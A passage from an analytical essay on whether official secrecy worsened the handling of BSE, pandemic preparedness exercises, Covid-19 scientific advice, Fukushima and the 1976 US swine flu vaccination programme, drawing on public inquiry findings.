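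Secrecy didn't cause the original misjudgement, though. The Independent quotes Phillips's finding about people in authority: "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen". Many could see objectively that the risk existed, but they kept quiet partly because they didn't take it seriously enough, and their silence then made others take it less seriously too.

Candour in 1990 would have come too late for people who had eaten infected tissue before the 1989 rule, but it would have come five years before inspectors found the spinal cord. It would have cost farmers some sales, but the reassurance only delayed that loss, since the European Union banned British beef exports within a week of the 1996 announcement. The reassurance also left the public feeling betrayed, much as later experiments on vaccine messages would lead us to expect.

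### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In 2016, British officials rehearsed responses to two large disease outbreaks. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry, describes what they learned and what they did about it.

| | Exercise Alice | Exercise Cygnus |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2016 | October 2016 |
| Imagined outbreak | MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, with 50 cases and about 650 contacts | An influenza pandemic affecting up to half the population, with 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths |
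| Some of the lessons | Plan for quarantine, expand testing and study South Korea's response to MERS | Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and hospitals and social care lacked spare capacity |
| Progress | Nobody was made responsible for the 12 actions, and officials completed only some | 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020 |

The lessons from Alice would have been particularly useful against Covid-19. South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak in 2015, then built a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. British officials planned a briefing on these measures but never wrote it. In September 2020 the health department acknowledged that understanding Asian countries' methods earlier might have helped it start building a testing system sooner.

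The public saw neither the Cygnus report nor the Alice report before the pandemic. After a newspaper obtained the Cygnus report, a local blog post, East Devon Watch's *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020), described its findings on 8 May 2020. The Alice report was public by October 2021, when the socialist news site WSWS (2021) covered its release.

Ministers and officials knew about the exercises, so secrecy can't have caused the neglect by keeping them ignorant. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza, but nobody mentioned the central conclusion of Cygnus, that the country wasn't ready. The committee never met again. It had asked for a board to improve the plans, but the board held no meetings for a year from November 2018, while many of the staff prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Matt Hancock, then the health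 secretary, told the Inquiry he had been reassured that "essentially everything was in hand".

The government had some reason to move the staff. A departure without a deal was a serious possibility with a fixed date, while a pandemic in any particular year was unlikely. Ministers also argued that preparing for the departure had brought in about 15,000 extra staff who could later work on Covid-19. But Hallett points out that the pandemic work was going to miss its 2018 deadline anyway. An official who ranked the two risks by likelihood would have put the departure first, while one who ranked them by expected deaths would probably have kept at least a small team working on pandemics. The government never said publicly which criterion it used.

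Hallett calls the lack of openness only "a possible cause" of the inaction, listing it after a shortage of resources, bureaucracy and poor institutional memory. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee was less cautious, concluding in 2021 that secrecy had hampered the country's preparations.

The caution seems right, because some of the main lessons were already public. In 2006 staff at Britain's Health Protection Agency published the agency's lessons from SARS in a medical journal. They wrote that contact tracing and quarantine could control such an outbreak, and that Britain had little spare capacity for a long one. In 2010 Deirdre Hine warned in her published review of the response to swine flu that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed health officials sooner. Neither publication led to a system that could trace contacts on a large scale.

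The best evidence that secrecy mattered comes from local government. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which plan for emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only after another body went to court in 2020. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". With earlier access, councils would have had more than three years to act on the findings.

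But the association told the Inquiry that it didn't learn of Alice until autumn 2022, about a year after the report became public. If an organisation with a strong interest in the subject could miss the report even after the pandemic, many others might have missed it had it been published in 2016.

A short list of unfinished work might have done more good than either report. A journalist may struggle to judge a quarantine plan but can easily ask why nobody is responsible for writing one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include a similar measure, which is that governments should publish the findings of each exercise within three months and a plan naming who will do what within six. At least every three years, governments should also give their legislatures a report comparing the cost of accepting each risk with the cost of reducing it.

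The Inquiry also recommended more outside challenge. It called groupthink "a systemic flaw" that affected officials, experts and ministers, according to Civil Service World. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on one advisory group, said government tasks had filled the group's agendas and left no time to think about the unexpected. Publishing those agendas might have let outsiders notice what was missing, but giving the scientists time to choose some of their own topics would have been a more direct fix. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, suggested reserving about 20% of their work for such topics.

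Hallett proposed outside red teams and an independent statutory body to assess the country's preparations. She called the body her most important recommendation, but ministers avoided creating it (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). In June 2025 the government marked the recommendation on regular reports to legislatures as closed (UK Government, 2025).

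### Scientific advice during Covid-19

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings together experts to advise the British government in a crisis. It first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. The government initially kept its members' names secret, saying that this kept them safe and shielded them from lobbying. The government published a list of members on 4 May and began to release SAGE's minutes on 29 May.

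SAGE's note of 18 February that the country could trace the contacts of only five new cases a week stayed private for another 101 days. If SAGE had published its minutes within a week, epidemiologists would have had the figure 20 days before the government introduced its first broad restrictions on 16 March. They could have pointed out that contact tracing would soon fail and asked what would replace it.

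In March some officials suggested that people would tire of restrictions that began too early, an idea that became known as "behavioural fatigue". More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government to publish its evidence for this. Members of the government's behavioural advisory group later said the idea hadn't come from them. Publishing the group's advice at once could have shown that while the timing of restrictions was still under discussion.

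On 4 May David King, a former chief scientific adviser, launched a rival group, Independent SAGE, which broadcast its meetings. Mark Walport, another former chief adviser, who had attended SAGE, told the Lords that there had been "far too little transparency at the beginning", according to Research Professional News.

The published SAGE minutes contained only part of the advice ministers received. A researcher quoted in the *Guardian* (Davis, 2021) pointed out that Whitty's advice outside SAGE stayed private, even though he and his colleagues must have given a great deal of it at the peak of the crisis.

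The early advice was also partly wrong. The BBC reports that leading advisers admitted underestimating how fast the virus was spreading and overestimating their ability to control it. Publishing the advice would have helped critics find such mistakes, but it might also have given the mistakes more authority, since ministers often said they were following the science. Critics would have had only a few weeks to change ministers' minds.

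Hallett's second report, published on 20 November 2025, covered decisions by all four UK governments. She summed up the response as "too little, too late". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives a modelled estimate that locking down on 16 March instead of 23 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Dunton (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that this would have cut deaths in the first wave by 48%.

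Ministers knew that up to 80% of the population could catch the virus in the reasonable worst case, so they can't blame all of the delay on a lack of information. But the health department had misled the rest of the government about its readiness. The report criticised Hancock for giving unjustified assurances and Chris Wormald, the department's most senior official, for failing to correct them. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) quotes the criticism that this "obscured reality and need for more action".

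Publishing the department's capacity could have informed the prime minister's office as well as the public. An adviser there who read about the five-case limit would have had good reason to question a claim that everything was ready, even if no voter had read about it.

Some important discussions were poorly recorded. In Scotland, First Minister Nicola Sturgeon held "gold command" meetings with a small group outside the full cabinet, often without formal minutes. Cobham reports in *Covid inquiry latest* that the Inquiry found these meetings reduced transparency. Neither later investigators nor absent ministers can assess reasons that nobody wrote down.

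Part of the problem in Northern Ireland was that ministers from rival parties leaked what colleagues had said in private. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry called decision-making there "chaotic and infected by political machination". It recommended that the UK's four governments publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups as early as possible. It also recommended that Northern Ireland's ministers have a duty to keep one another's views confidential. These recommendations are consistent with the studies of committees, in which publicity did most harm when outsiders could judge individual members by what they recommended.

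The Inquiry also wanted advisers to get help with their personal and online security. Strangers had threatened several scientists after they became well known, so the government's original worry about naming them had some basis.

In its response, the UK Government (2026) accepted that the previous government had failed to turn scientific advice into policy "in a transparent, methodical way". It said it would try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes "as soon as practicably possible" in future emergencies. But it didn't accept a firm duty to do so, and its grounds for secrecy are much broader than the Inquiry's.

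| The Inquiry's examples of good reasons to withhold advice | Further considerations in the government's response |
|---|---|
| Commercial confidentiality | The nature of the emergency |
| Personal safety | How mature the advice is |
| National security | Public opinion |
| Legal privilege | Whether publication could have unintended or harmful results |

Some of the additions are reasonable, since a first estimate can change within hours. But "public opinion" could justify withholding almost any unwelcome advice. Ministers who feared an over-reaction to BSE could have used it to withhold advice throughout the early 1990s. A deadline would make this harder, for example by requiring publication within seven days unless a named official gives a reason for delay.

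### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down over the next few days. Japan had a computer system called SPEEDI for predicting where radioactive material would drift. The accident had cut off the data on how much the reactors were releasing, so the operators entered an assumed amount. The results could indicate the direction the material would travel but not the dose people would receive.

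Officials had the first forecasts within hours, but the government published none until 23 March. The science ministry had been giving them to the American military since 14 March. Thousands of people from the town of Namie had fled north-west to the Tsushima district. The heaviest contamination spread in that direction on 15 March.

Investigators of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident disagreed about whether publishing forecasts of the radiation's spread would have helped. The government's committee, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, concluded in 2012 that the forecasts could have helped towns choose when and in which direction to leave. The commission that Japan's parliament appointed thought the forecasts were too unreliable to base the first evacuation orders on, because they lacked data on the release of radioactive material.

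Both conclusions can be right. The government can't use a forecast that gives only a direction to decide how far from the plant to evacuate people. But a family choosing between two equally good shelters, one to the north-west and one to the south, loses little by avoiding the forecast direction, even if the forecast is often wrong. The forecasts would have needed frequent updates because the wind changed several times. They were published on 23 March, too late to help with either decision.

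The government kept secret a more frightening document, a worst-case study that the nuclear expert Shunsuke Kondo produced on 25 March at the prime minister's request. Kondo concluded that if further explosions forced workers to abandon the plant and its stored fuel melted, people as far as 250 km away, including those in Tokyo, might have to leave their homes. Only a small group of officials saw the study, and the public learned its details the following winter. Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the accident response, said that there would have been enough time to evacuate and that releasing the study would have caused unnecessary worry.

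This decision is easier to defend. The study wouldn't have given people in Tokyo a reason to do anything different that day, and a mass departure could have been deadly. Dozens of hospital patients near the plant had already died during or soon after hurried evacuations. Officials also sensibly acted on the study, for example by strengthening the pool that held the fourth reactor's used fuel. But research on disasters gives little reason to assume that people would have panicked, and the study's discovery made later reassurances harder to believe.

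The power company, TEPCO, also avoided the word "meltdown" until May. Its manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5% of a reactor's core, and by 14 March its instruments indicated far more damage than that. Nobody outside the company could hold TEPCO to that definition because the manual was private.

Secrecy before the accident may have mattered more. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant, which was defended against waves of only about 6 metres. They based this on an official assessment, public since 2002, that put the chance of a large tsunami-producing earthquake somewhere along that coast at about 20% within 30 years. Managers asked for more research instead of building new defences. TEPCO didn't give the regulator the figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

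Of these cases, this one shows most clearly how secrecy kept people from challenging a poor priority. Without it, local people and independent engineers would have had nearly three years to press for waterproof doors or a generator on higher ground, which take less time to build than a sea wall. The parliamentary commission called the accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators.

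In 2022, however, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, because a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a wider range of directions. The ruling suggests that even a timely disclosure can lead to the wrong precaution.

### What inquiries miss

Inquiries have a major advantage over surveys and laboratory experiments, because investigators can read what real officials wrote before the outcome was known. For its first report alone, the Covid-19 Inquiry used legal powers to gather documents, more than 18,000 of which were relevant, and took over 200 witness statements. But the cases that inquiries investigate are a poor sample.

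To find out whether secrecy makes failure more likely, investigators have to examine programmes that worked as well as those that failed. Suppose a government runs 160 secret programmes and 40 open ones, and 10% of each group fail. Secret programmes will account for 16 of the 20 failures, so investigators who study only the failures might blame secrecy, even though secret programmes failed no more often than open ones.

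Governments rarely order inquiries into successes. In October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for nearly a week before telling the public about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many historians think the delay helped them move away from an immediate air strike. The Bank of England's secret loans of 2008 are an unusual case of an apparent success that was reviewed. In 2012 Ian Plenderleith, a former Bank official, concluded that the loans had worked but recommended improvements in how the Bank handled them.

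Hindsight adds a further distortion. Anyone who reads the Alice report today notices quarantine and coronaviruses, because we know what came next. In 2016 it was one of many reports competing for attention, and most of the others warned of emergencies that haven't happened. Phillips had instructions to allow for hindsight, but nobody can completely set aside what they know about the outcome.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

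Inquiries sometimes examine an over-reaction instead, as one did after a very public decision in the United States. In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died after catching a new influenza virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that the virus had infected other soldiers too. On 24 March President Gerald Ford appeared on television with the vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin and announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Congress debated the plan and provided $135 million.

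The pandemic never came. The vaccination programme started in October and reached more than 40 million people before officials suspended it in December, after some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

The new health secretary asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticised experts for being too confident on thin evidence and officials for committing to more than they needed to. Health officials had presented Ford with a single decision to produce a vaccine and give it to everyone, though he could have decided on each step separately.

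Neither publicity nor the offer of a private conversation brought out the experts' doubts. Their private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2% to 20%, but nobody gave President Ford those figures. Before the announcement, Ford asked a meeting of experts whether anyone disagreed and offered to see doubters alone. Nobody came forward, perhaps because the experts knew that he was about to go on television.

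An invented example shows why separating the two decisions mattered:

| | Vaccinate everyone at once | Make the vaccine and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted if a pandemic comes | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Deaths from side effects if none comes | 30 | 0 |

Vaccinating at once averts 20,000 more deaths if there is a pandemic and causes 30 if there isn't. Judged by deaths alone, it is the better choice if the chance of a pandemic is above about 0.15%. On these figures, even the most sceptical expert's estimate of 2% would have justified the plan in March. By October the virus had not spread anywhere outside Fort Dix, even during the southern hemisphere's winter, so the chance could have been below 0.15%. Officials also could not know in advance how common the side effects would be, which was another reason to keep reviewing the decision.

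The government had announced its decision without publishing an estimate of the risk or saying what evidence would lead it to stop. Ford's public promise committed the government to a plan that made less sense every month. Stopping in August would have meant admitting a mistake during an election campaign.

Neustadt and Fineberg also wrote knowing that the virus had not returned that winter. If it had, investigators might have praised Ford's decision and asked why the vaccinations hadn't started sooner.
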